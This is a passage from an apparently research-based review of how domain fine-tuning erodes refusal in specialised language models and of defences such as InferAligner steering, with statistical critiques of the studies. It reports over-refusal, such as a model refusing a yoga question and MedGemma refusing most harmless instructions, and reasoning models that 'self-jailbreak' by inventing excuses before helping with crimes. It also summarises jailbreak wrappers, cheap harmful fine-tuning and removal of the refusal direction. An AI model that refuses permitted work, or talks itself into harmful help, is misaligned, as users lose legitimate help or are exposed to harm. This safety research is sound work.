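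The two prompt-based defences add text to each request. Self-Reminder places instructions before and after the user's message to discourage harmful content, while Goal Priority adds an instruction to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The models still produced a good deal of harmful content with either defence, and Self-Reminder coincided with a small rise in successful jailbreaks against the medical model. Goal Priority worked best on the mathematics model. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in step-by-step reasoning made this model better at following the prompt.

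The training with 100 safety examples bears on premise 2, that full alignment training takes too many resources. The developer mixes 100 harmful instructions, each with a safe response from GPT-3.5 Turbo, into the domain data. This takes almost no extra data or computing, and it stopped plain harmful requests about as well as InferAligner did. It also left the finance model's accuracy unchanged. But around one in seven jailbreaks still succeeded against the finance and mathematics models, so this small amount of training did not replace the chat model's much more extensive safety training. The medical model resisted jailbreaks far better, but the experiment does not establish why.

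InferAligner also worked on specialised models built from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and two Chinese models, Qwen-7B and InternLM-7B, using vectors from each model's chat version. InternLM's chat model had weaker safety training, so Wang and colleagues doubled *α* to 8.0. They then applied Llama 2 chat's vectors to LLaVA, a model derived from Llama 2 that also accepts images. It refused all 100 requests in a test that combined harmful instructions with pictures. The steering hardly slowed LLaVA, whereas the long Goal Priority prompt slowed it severely.

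### Why the vector has to come from the chat model

Wang and colleagues tested whether the borrowed vector was necessary by replacing it with the specialist model's own. Adding the specialist model's vector did little to reduce the attack success rate. Subtracting it reduced the rate a lot, but the answers were often unclear or irrelevant.

The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade each answer from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe), which helped distinguish refusals from muddled answers. Subtracting the specialist model's vector produced answers that mostly scored between 2.5 and 3.5, and these were harmless only because they were too muddled to be useful. Adding the chat model's vector produced clear refusals, while subtracting it made the answers more harmful than without steering.

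The specialist's own vector is good enough to operate the gate, so a model with no dedicated safety training separates these harmful prompts from the harmless ones internally. But adding more of that vector doesn't produce a refusal, presumably because the specialist's training hadn't linked the difference to refusing. The chat model's vector includes that link. The results with its sign reversed are also evidence against the idea that any large disturbance would have lowered the attack success rate.

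With InferAligner, refusals could be quite useful. For example, the mathematics model that had explained insider trading now declined to do so and offered advice on preventing it.

Wang and colleagues describe a simpler version for developers who have no aligned chat model to borrow from. It returns a fixed refusal whenever the gate opens, and they report a similar effect. If so, the gate provides most of the protection, and the borrowed vector mainly improves the wording. The simpler version is in effect a guard model made from the specialist model's own activations, so its quality depends on which requests it stops.

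### What unchanged accuracy means

Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always chooses the most probable next token, so each model always gives the same answer to the same question. A specialist with InferAligner behaves identically to one without it while the gate is closed, so its accuracy can fall only if the gate opens on test questions.

The identical scores therefore suggest that the gate almost never opened on medical questions. The specialist gets 42.7% of these questions right, so if every opening produced a refusal, opening on 1% of them would lower accuracy by about 0.4 points. A drop of less than 0.1 points would mean that the gate opened on fewer than about 0.25% of questions, or about three of the 1,273 in MedQA's standard test set.

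The gate's ability to tell exam questions from AdvBench prompts is a success, since a gate that confused patient histories with crimes would be useless to a doctor. But this result does not show that a model can keep its medical skill while being steered towards harmlessness, because the steering was almost certainly off when the skill was tested. InferAligner avoids the tension between premises 1 and 3, that safety and skill may depend on the same weights, by sorting requests into two groups and using a different version of the model for each.

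### Missing safety and eroded safety

The last row of the results table, which covers specialists built on Llama 2 chat, matters most for a developer's choice. These specialists gave three, one and three harmful answers to the 456 plain requests, while undefended specialists with the same kinds of domain training but built on the raw version gave 175, 144 and 168.

In finance, medicine and mathematics alike, the gap reflects refusal training that the raw version never had. InferAligner supplied the missing safety, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it can restore safety lost in fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues did not apply the method to the chat-based specialists, which had lost hardly any. The ordinary conversations in those models' training data may have helped to preserve their refusals, so a firm that fine-tunes a chat model on domain data alone might not get the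 same result.

A developer who can use InferAligner can usually also build on the chat model, because the method already requires an aligned model with the same number of layers and activation size as the specialist. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) points out that this restricts the method to pairs from one model family, and proposes a way to steer across families. Starting from the chat model would have prevented almost all the harmful answers to plain requests, with no gate to maintain. Wang and colleagues themselves describe this approach as widely used and effective.

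On plain requests, InferAligner's advantage over chat-based specialists is at most three requests in 456. Its advantage is larger on jailbreaks, where the chat-based specialists answered 5, 7 and 13 of the 500 prompts harmfully, compared with 1, 0 and 0 with InferAligner. But those 500 prompts contain only 50 different requests, so one weakness can account for several failures. InferAligner is more clearly useful to a firm that already has a good specialist built on a raw base model and doesn't want to retrain it.

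### Are the accuracy gaps real?

The remaining argument for starting from the raw model is accuracy. The chat-based specialists scored 2.1 points lower in medicine and 2.2 points lower in mathematics, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the alignment tax. In finance, however, the chat-based specialist scored 0.8 points higher.

Test questions are a sample of all the questions that one could ask, so some difference between two models would appear by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate this noise when comparing language models. If two models have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* questions, and one treats their results as independent, the standard error of the gap is

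√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value, as Anthropic explains in its guide to the same approach. For medicine, *p*₁ is 0.427, *p*₂ is 0.406 and *n* is 1,273, so the standard error is 1.95 percentage points. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions, so the standard error for mathematics is 1.89 points.

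| Accuracy compared with the undefended specialist | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 2 chat | −2.1 ± 3.8 | −2.2 ± 3.7 |
| 100 safety examples in training | −2.6 ± 3.8 | −2.3 ± 3.7 |

All four intervals include zero. They are somewhat too wide, because both models in each comparison answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the margins would shrink to about 2.7 points in medicine and 2.6 in mathematics, but each gap taken alone would still be within its margin of error.

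Combining the medicine and mathematics results gives a slightly firmer answer. Starting with the chat model lowers the score by an average of 2.15 points, with a margin of error of 2.7 points if the results are independent and 1.9 points if their correlation is 0.5. A small alignment tax is therefore more likely than not, but the experiment is not conclusive. The calculation also leaves out random variation in training. For example, fine-tuning the same model again with the examples in a different order would change its score a little, and the comparison can't separate that change from the effect of the starting point.

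The finance gap is harder to assess because Wang and colleagues do not explain how they combined accuracy on three tasks into one number. At accuracies around 93%, a gap of 0.8 points would be distinguishable from chance only with about 7,500 or more test items, treated as a single pool with independent results. The gap does show that the chat model's safety training did not visibly lower its accuracy in finance. Some prompts also seemed to raise medical accuracy, by 0.7 and 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompts' wording encouraged the model to answer, but chance explains differences of that size just as well.

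### Vectors and test prompts from one dataset

Measured rates of zero need error bars too, but the formula above fails for them. With no harmful answers, *p* is zero and so is the standard error, which would imply perfect certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars of this kind suit tests with thousands of items and are unreliable on small ones. A simple alternative is the rule of three. If none of *n* independent trials produces a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. For 456 requests that is about 0.7%, which is also the rate measured for two of the chat-based specialists.

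The 456 requests are far from independent, however. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a GSM8K sample of the same size. If the 456 requests amounted to only 100 distinct ones, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to 3%.

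The duplication also weakens the separation between building the method and testing it. Wang and colleagues drew their 64 harmful prompts at random from AdvBench and tested on the rest, so many test prompts must have closely resembled the ones used to produce the vectors. They also chose the steering strength using 40 prompts from the test set, but this matters less because they were setting one number and made little effort to optimise it.

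A more serious worry is that the gate may detect how a prompt is worded rather than whether it is harmful. AdvBench consists of commands, such as a demand for instructions on identity theft, while TruthfulQA consists mainly of questions. A difference of means between them will include the difference between commands and questions, along with any difference in vocabulary. A gate could separate the two datasets very well using those features alone.

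Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *False Sense of Security* that detectors of this kind do rely on such features. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on models' last-token activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. Probes trained on other collections of harmful prompts recognised between 0.4% and 43.4% of the prompts in AdvBench as harmful.

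They then rewrote harmful prompts to be innocent while keeping the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe that had scored 99.5% on the original AdvBench prompts classified only 20.6% of the innocent versions correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. Rewording the innocent versions to change their structure brought accuracy back to 96.0%, so the probe had depended heavily on sentence structure.

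These probes were trained classifiers, most of them reading a model's final layer, whereas InferAligner's gate compares averages in a layer chosen for its accuracy. Both separate activations with a linear boundary, so the gate may well share the probes' weakness, but nobody can infer how badly from the probes alone. The jailbreak results are some evidence in the gate's favour, because role-play scenarios and optimised suffixes change a prompt's form a great deal and the gate still caught almost every request that would have led to harm. But each of those prompts contained an AdvBench request, and the test included no innocent requests in the same jailbreak wrappers, so a gate that opened on anything resembling a jailbreak would have scored just as well.

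### Borderline questions

The domain tests contain almost nothing that a cautious model might mistake for a harmful request. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason the prompt-based defences reduced accuracy so little. Their own method benefited in the same way, because classifying a headline about the gold price or working out the cost of a basket of apples does not test its gate.

Specialised models receive harder questions in real use. For example, a compliance officer may ask a finance model how traders hide insider dealing so that she can detect it, and a toxicologist may ask a medical model which common drugs are deadliest in combination. Both questions use words that also appear in criminal requests, and whether the gate opens depends only on the prompt's activation. If it opens for the compliance officer, the model treats her question as it would an inside trader's.

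XSTest, a set of prompts made for this problem, includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes in *False Sense of Security* wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. How often InferAligner's gate would wrongly flag them is unknown. XSTest covers general questions, so even a good score wouldn't show how the gate handles professional ones.

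False alarms also matter more in real use because harmful requests are rarer there. Half of the 128 prompts used to set the threshold were harmful. Suppose a hospital's model receives 10,000 questions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A gate that opens on every harmful question and on 2% of the others will open about 210 times, and about 200 of those will be mistakes.

Later researchers have tried other ways of making steering depend on the request. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares several, including AlphaSteer, which replaces the all-or-nothing gate with a steering vector that varies with the input. Researchers have also begun to measure the effect on legitimate users when choosing how hard to steer. Wang and colleagues chose *α* by its effect on harmful prompts, which does not measure over-refusal. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tests three strengths of refusal steering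 against both jailbreaks and over-refusal tests. The strength the researchers judged best still raised over-refusal on XSTest by about 10 percentage points.

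## How much safety domain fine-tuning removes

Premise 1 is that training on domain data leaves a model unsafe, or less safe than it was before. For a specialist built on an aligned chat model, testing this means giving the same harmful requests to the specialist and to its parent, the model that the developer fine-tuned. The parent's results are needed to measure how much safety fine-tuning removed, because a specialist that answers 60% of harmful requests may have lost most of its safety, or its parent may already have answered 60%.

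### The first measurements

Qi and colleagues made such comparisons in 2023 with the chat version of Llama 2 7B and with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned each model for one pass through the data on Alpaca and on Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. For Llama 2, they trained all the weights and used Meta's official settings. The table gives the harmfulness rate, which is the share of responses to which GPT-4 gave the worst of five grades.

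| Model | Training data | Parent | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Deliberate attacks did far more damage than benign training. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 88.8%. Benign training consistently weakened both models' safety more on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other categories. Economic harm and fraud are obvious ways to misuse a finance model.

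The results showed that harmless data can weaken refusals. They didn't measure the effect of medical or financial data, because Alpaca and Dolly teach a model to follow instructions in general.

### Healthcare, law and finance

The most complete test on specialised data comes from Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*. It covers three small chat models, three fields, two versions of the training data, four training methods and three random seeds, which makes 216 runs. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.)

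The healthcare data was 9,502 questions from medical exams and research abstracts. The legal data came from court cases and contracts, and the finance data from question-and-answer pairs and sentiment labels, with up to 15,000 examples for each field. The standard training method was LoRA on a compressed copy of the model. To test safety, Paramkusham gave each model 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and used no jailbreaks. An answer counted as a refusal if its first 600 characters contained one of 24 phrases such as "I cannot".

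The table shows attack success rates after standard training on the unaltered data, averaged over the three seeds.

| Model | Parent | Healthcare | Legal | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama refused nothing before training, so training could not make it refuse less. Paramkusham also trained every model on a second version of the data, with misleading statements inserted into about 60% of the examples. For the two aligned models, ASR rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, field and data version. The average change across all 12 was an increase of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase was 10.3 points. After healthcare training, Gemma answered about 24 of 200 harmful requests, up from 3.

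Eleven of the 12 comparisons showed a rise, so domain training probably weakens refusals a little. The evidence is weaker than 12 separate trials would be, because each model's six results share one parent measurement, and Paramkusham ran no formal significance tests. The misleading statements had no consistent effect, making the rise smaller in four of the six pairs but larger for Llama in finance.

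Rises of this size are consistent with the rates of under 1% that Wang and colleagues measured on plain requests to their chat-based specialists. With rates that low, the specialists can't have lost much safety on such requests, whatever their parent model scored. Paramkusham's result extends this finding to models trained without the ordinary conversations that Wang and colleagues mixed into their data. Neither experiment shows how much resistance to jailbreaks such training removes, because Paramkusham tested only direct requests and Wang and colleagues did not report the parent's results.

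Gemma's truthfulness changed more than its refusals did. Paramkusham used a version of TruthfulQA that measures how much probability a model gives to true answers compared with common misconceptions. Gemma's score fell from 53.1% to 46.2% after healthcare training and to 47.5% after finance training, but barely changed after legal training. Llama lost 2.6 points after healthcare training and gained about 2 points after both finance and legal training. A doctor using the healthcare version of Gemma would therefore have more reason to worry about false answers to ordinary questions than about its slightly weaker refusals.

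### False collapses

The first version of Paramkusham's study reported that legal training raised Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate (ASR) from 13.0% to 70.2%, but most of the answers counted as failures were refusals. The trained model wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the scoring program recognised only the straight one. After Paramkusham converted the apostrophes and rescored the same answers, the rise was from 8.5% to 10.2%. The second version of the paper contains both sets of figures because it still prints the old conclusion after the new one.

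Mistakes like this are a particular danger in before-and-after comparisons because fine-tuning also changes a model's punctuation and phrasing, so a scoring rule that works on the original model may fail on the fine-tuned one.

Using a language model as the judge avoids the apostrophe problem but introduces others. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests, with Llama Guard as judge. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B's harmfulness rate seemed to rise from 6.8% to 35.8%. The researchers read the Qwen models' output and found that the models had learned to answer in single letters, even to harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe, although a reply of "C" to a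 request for malware gives the user no help.

Keyword matching can produce the same mistake, since an answer of just "C" contains no refusal phrase. Paramkusham's healthcare data consisted largely of multiple-choice questions, so single-letter answers may account for some of Gemma's 10.3-point rise. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a second language model, alongside any safety score. High perplexity may mean the answers are incoherent.

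Whether mathematics training appears to make a model safer or more dangerous can depend on the test questions. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the mathematics dataset GSM8K, its harmfulness rate was well below its parent's on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, but above its parent's on those drawn from BeaverTails.

### Medical and scientific models as released

Published medical models are made by a more complex process than laboratory fine-tuning runs. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, for example to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke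 the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

Seven of the 14 medical models broke the principles less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models broke them 3.4 percentage points less often, a difference well within what chance would produce. The direction of the difference depended on who made the model. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was safer than its counterpart at 27 billion parameters and less safe at 4 billion.

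This is weak evidence that medical training preserves safety, because many of the models had little safety to preserve. All 17 Llama-based models in the study, medical and general, broke the principles in more than 60% of cases, and their average was 80.7%. The comparison also reflects each developer's whole training process, which may include general conversations or further alignment training as well as medical text. It does suggest that a buyer can't predict a model's safety from the fact that it is medical.

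*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested six specialist science models on 3,000 harmful requests that require expert knowledge, spread evenly over biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The models gave answers that broke the researchers' policy to between 59.3% and 91.5% of the requests. BioMistral-7B, a biomedical model, had the highest rate, above all 26 general models in the main comparison. Among the general models, the rate was 20.4% for GPT-5, 54.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 84.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

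Jiang and colleagues did not test the models from which the specialists were fine-tuned, so their results do not measure how much safety was lost in fine-tuning. The researchers suggest the rates are high because some specialists may have lost their alignment during domain training, while others started from raw base models and never received enough alignment training. Their results cannot distinguish between these causes.

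The test also pushes the rates up because the researchers kept requests that could draw a harmful answer from at least one of three general models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four of the six specialised models are about that size. Even so, the absolute rate is what matters to a hospital choosing among finished models. By that standard, none of the six would be safe to offer to the public without further protection.

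### Mathematics and reasoning

Experiments that fine-tune on GSM8K usually test the parent model too, but their results differ on how much safety is lost. Shang and colleagues measured an 11.58-point rise in attack success rate (ASR), while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found much smaller changes and one large improvement. For each model, the table from Vishnubhotla and colleagues reports the trained version with the highest accuracy.

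| Model | Harmful answers: parent | Harmful answers: after GSM8K | Accuracy: parent | Accuracy: after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 9.7% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 45.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 44.4% | 76.8% |

Qwen3 4B started with by far the highest rate of harmful answers, so it had the most room to improve. The other three models became much more accurate, while their rates of harmful answers rose by less than two points.

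A newer experiment, reported in *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), found a heavy loss of safety. Safety training lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's harmfulness score from 0.430 to 0.350, where lower is safer. Training on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, then raised it to 0.637, more than cancelling that benefit. Training on either of two text-classification tasks instead raised it to about 0.55. The safety training was fairly weak, which limits what the result implies for models aligned by large laboratories.

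GSM8K's solutions are a few lines long. Many specialist mathematics models now learn from much longer reasoning, and write out their own reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that this kind of training can damage safety far more than training on short solutions. It tested published reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained mainly on mathematics, science or code, on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test set. Attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models built from them.

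In many cases the model's reasoning included a justification for helping. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model described the request as problematic in its reasoning. The reasoning then raised the possibility that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this, and the model gave detailed advice. Other models' reasoning concluded that a question must be hypothetical or meant for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the kind of excuse that a human attacker would normally have to invent.

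The training data had not taught these excuses directly. The researchers found none of the typical phrases in the 1,000 examples used to train one of the models, s1.1. The models could still identify harmful requests. When asked whether the StrongREJECT requests were safe, they correctly classified 95% to 99% as unsafe, and in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases they had identified the request as harmful or illegal in their chain of thought.

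However, self-jailbreaking occurred in only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, so it explains only part of the models' compliance. Yong and Bach also found that reasoning training had made s1.1 more inclined to comply as soon as it finished reading a harmful request, before it had produced any reasoning.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues. Both teams graded answers from 1 to 5, but Yong and Bach counted a score of 2 or higher as a successful attack, while Qi and colleagues counted only a 5. A stricter definition of harm would lower the 60% to 95% range, but it would also lower the parent models' rates. The large difference between parent and descendant strongly supports premise 1 for reasoning models, whereas ordinary GSM8K training gives it only mixed support.

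### What governs the size of the loss

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the training settings. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples each update averages over. A high learning rate with small batches produces large, erratic changes, and Qi and colleagues had already noticed that such settings damaged safety more. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor settings, more than any inherent conflict between skill and safety, cause most of the loss.

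After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama 2 7B chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 15.96%. A search for better settings lowered this to 4.62% on the same data and raised the model's score for following instructions from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. More of the damage remained in other models. For a Phi model with 3 billion parameters, better settings lowered ASR from 49.04% to 18.27%. The better settings also reduced Llama's performance on complex but harmless prompts from 80.5% to 74.8%, a decline that the instruction score did not capture.

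LoRA also helped preserve safety. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on Dolly, its ASR was 3.72% with LoRA and 15.96% with full fine-tuning. This may partly explain why Paramkusham and Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who all used LoRA, found smaller losses than Qi and colleagues, who trained all of Llama 2's weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that safety is more fragile than helpfulness. When they added random noise to the weights, the model began to answer harmful requests well before its general performance collapsed.

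Their own method keeps a running average of the weights during training:

*θ̄ₜ* = *η* *θ̄ₜ*₋₁ + (1 − *η*) *θₜ*

where *θₜ* is the current set of weights, *θ̄ₜ* is the average and *η* sets how much of the previous average to keep. It reduced ASR on Dolly to 2.70%. Kim and colleagues explain this by the average's link to the original, safe model, but the formula gives that explanation limited support. With *η* at 0.25, the value behind this result, the starting weights' own share of the average after *t* steps is 0.25 to the power *t*, which is less than a thousandth after five steps. The measured improvement may be real, but something else probably accounts for it.

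Findings differ on how the number of training epochs affects safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally saw safety worsen in the first two epochs and then recover. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed high with further training. They cite 2024 work by Lyu and colleagues in which harmfulness also tended to increase with more epochs.

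The prompt template, the fixed text and markers that surround each message, also matters. Lyu and colleagues proposed controlling the template in training and in use to preserve alignment. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing. Paramkusham trained models with an Alpaca-style template but tested them with their original chat templates. If some of the change in behaviour is tied to the training template, a firm that uses that template with its customers could see a larger loss of safety than Paramkusham measured.

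Some datasets hardly damage safety. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ORCA, a set of detailed answers generated by GPT-4, and measured an ASR of 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. The same settings had produced an ASR of 15.96% on Dolly. Fraser and colleagues tested whether the novelty of the answers causes the damage. They trained a model on Dolly and Alpaca after replacing the answers with ones the model had written itself. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, which suggests that the damage comes mainly from pushing a model towards unfamiliar content or style, not from the training process itself.

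Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, studied how closely the new task resembles the model's original refusal training data. They taught copies of the base Llama 2 7B model to hold conversations, giving some the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later task and others the 5,000 least similar. They then trained all the copies on Alpaca. Afterwards, the harmfulness rate was 44.7% for the copies with similar safety data and 39.7% for those with dissimilar data. The largest gap that the researchers highlight, 10.33 points, appeared when they also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca training.

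Similarity matters less than the amount of safety data in these results. The full set of about 7,700 safety examples gave a rate of 32.3%, lower than either selection of 5,000. With 1,000 examples, a random selection did worse than both the most similar and the least similar examples, so the effect of similarity isn't consistent. Kim and colleagues' results may even show the opposite relationship, because ORCA resembled a safety dataset more closely than Dolly or Alpaca did and caused almost no damage. However, their similarity scores were all close to zero, and they compared only three datasets.

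Finally, training runs that differ only in their random seed can give different results. Fraser and colleagues repeated each of their runs with five seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, the share of 440 harmful requests that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled varied from 73% to 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. They describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but the checkpoints they link to are the raw base versions. If they used those, their experiment still shows how noisy the measurements are, but it is poor evidence of how much refusal training the models lost.

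A gap of a few points between one parent and one fine-tuned model could therefore easily be due to chance. Paramkusham's three seeds give a more reliable estimate than one, but the standard deviation between them reached 4.3 points, more than the average rise of 3.3.

### Protective measures

Paramkusham tried three ways of preventing the loss of safety, and none of them reduced ASR in the two aligned models. All three used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the better of two responses in a conversation.

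The first method applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) after domain training. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, using the loss

−ln σ(*m*)

where *m* measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred response than a reference model does. If the model has learned nothing from the pairs, *m* is zero, σ(*m*) is one half and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. The training logs showed a loss of about 0.693 throughout. ASR did not change because the training had not taken hold, so this run says little about whether DPO could protect a specialist.

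The second method, safety replay, mixed preferred responses from HH-RLHF into the domain data. It raised ASR by 9.6 points on average compared with standard training, and by 44.7 points for Gemma in healthcare. Results also varied widely with the seed. Three otherwise identical runs of Gemma on finance data gave ASRs of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. In law and finance, the replay runs used over four times as much domain data as the standard runs, which could have contributed to the higher ASR. In healthcare, both used the same amount.

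The third method trained a separate safety adapter and merged it with the domain adapter at half strength. ASR rose by 1.3 points on average, and Gemma lost a further 3.8 points of truthfulness. An earlier attempt had raised ASR by 9.1 points because of how it combined the adapters. The correct merge adds the products of the adapters' *B* and *A* matrices:

*B*_d *A*_d + ½ *B*_s *A*_s

where d stands for domain and s for safety. The earlier version added the matrices first and multiplied afterwards. The result contains the unwanted terms ½ *B*_d *A*_s and ½ *B*_s *A*_d, which mix parts of the two adapters that were never trained to work together, and it reduces the safety adapter's own contribution to a quarter.

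The choice of safety data probably explains much of the failure. Most of the preferred responses in HH-RLHF are helpful answers, and few are refusals. Gemma already refused almost everything harmful before any further training, and the safety data trained it to comply more often. When Paramkusham applied the safety adapter to it without any domain training, ASR rose from 1.5% to 24.5%.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that needs no safety data. It treats the difference in weights between a base model and its aligned version as the direction of safety, and adjusts the parts of a LoRA update that stray too far from it. On GSM8K it worked well for Llama 3.1 8B, lowering harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% while reducing accuracy by less than one point. On a set of science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Qwen3 8B was both less accurate and less safe than the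 version trained without it. In *Beyond Average Safety*, SafeLoRA kept Qwen-3.5-4B's harmfulness score at 0.358 after GSM8K training, but did so by preventing the model from learning mathematics. Its accuracy was 13.5%, compared with 17.0% before training and 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

A reminder in the prompt is not a dependable substitute either. Nakao and Takemoto added Self-Reminder's instructions to the 17 least safe models in their robot test, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, the small version of MedGemma refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

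Adding examples of actual refusals to the training data has worked better. Qi and colleagues mixed 250 of them into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, still far above the original model's 5.5%. Using 1,000 brought no further improvement. Yong and Bach had more success with only 50 examples, each with reasoning about safety. After training on these alongside its usual data, s1.1 refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability.

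## Where refusal sits in a model and how far it separates from skill

If 50 safety examples can make a reasoning model refuse almost every harmful request, refusal may depend on only a small part of what the model has learned. This matters for premise 3, that safety can be added without disturbing skill. Refusal would be easy to repair or add if it relied on a small mechanism that skill doesn't use, but changing a mechanism they share would probably affect both.

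### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether difference-of-means vectors like InferAligner's cause refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed such vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and several token positions. They kept the vector that controlled refusal best and called it the refusal direction.

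A difference in averages shows only a correlation, so the direction might track harmful topics without affecting how the model responds to them. To test for an effect, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the models' activations, and the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, was asked for three health benefits of yoga and replied that the information could be dangerous. The first result shows that these models need the direction to refuse reliably, and the second shows that adding it is enough to produce a refusal.

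Removing the refusal direction barely affected most measures of skill. The accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model went from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K and from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 2.3 points, and the other models' scores on that test fell too. Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. A small effect on skill was expected, because they had chosen each direction partly for how little else changed when it was removed, but the result still shows that a refusal direction can be removed with little loss of skill.

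Under Premise 3, however, a developer wants to add refusal rather than remove it. Adding the refusal direction on every request makes the model refuse harmless ones, such as questions about yoga, so InferAligner uses a gate to control when the direction is added.

Later work found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, reading the first from the user's instruction and the second from just after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested similarly classified requests as unsafe and then helped with them.

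*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacked an ability or enough information. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A hospital is therefore unlikely to avoid over-refusal just by adding a more specialised direction.

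### Conflicting gradients

Nothing about a patient case or an algebra problem tells a model to help with fraud, so researchers have had to explain why training on such data can weaken refusals. The oldest of the three main accounts concerns gradients. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines a conflict as

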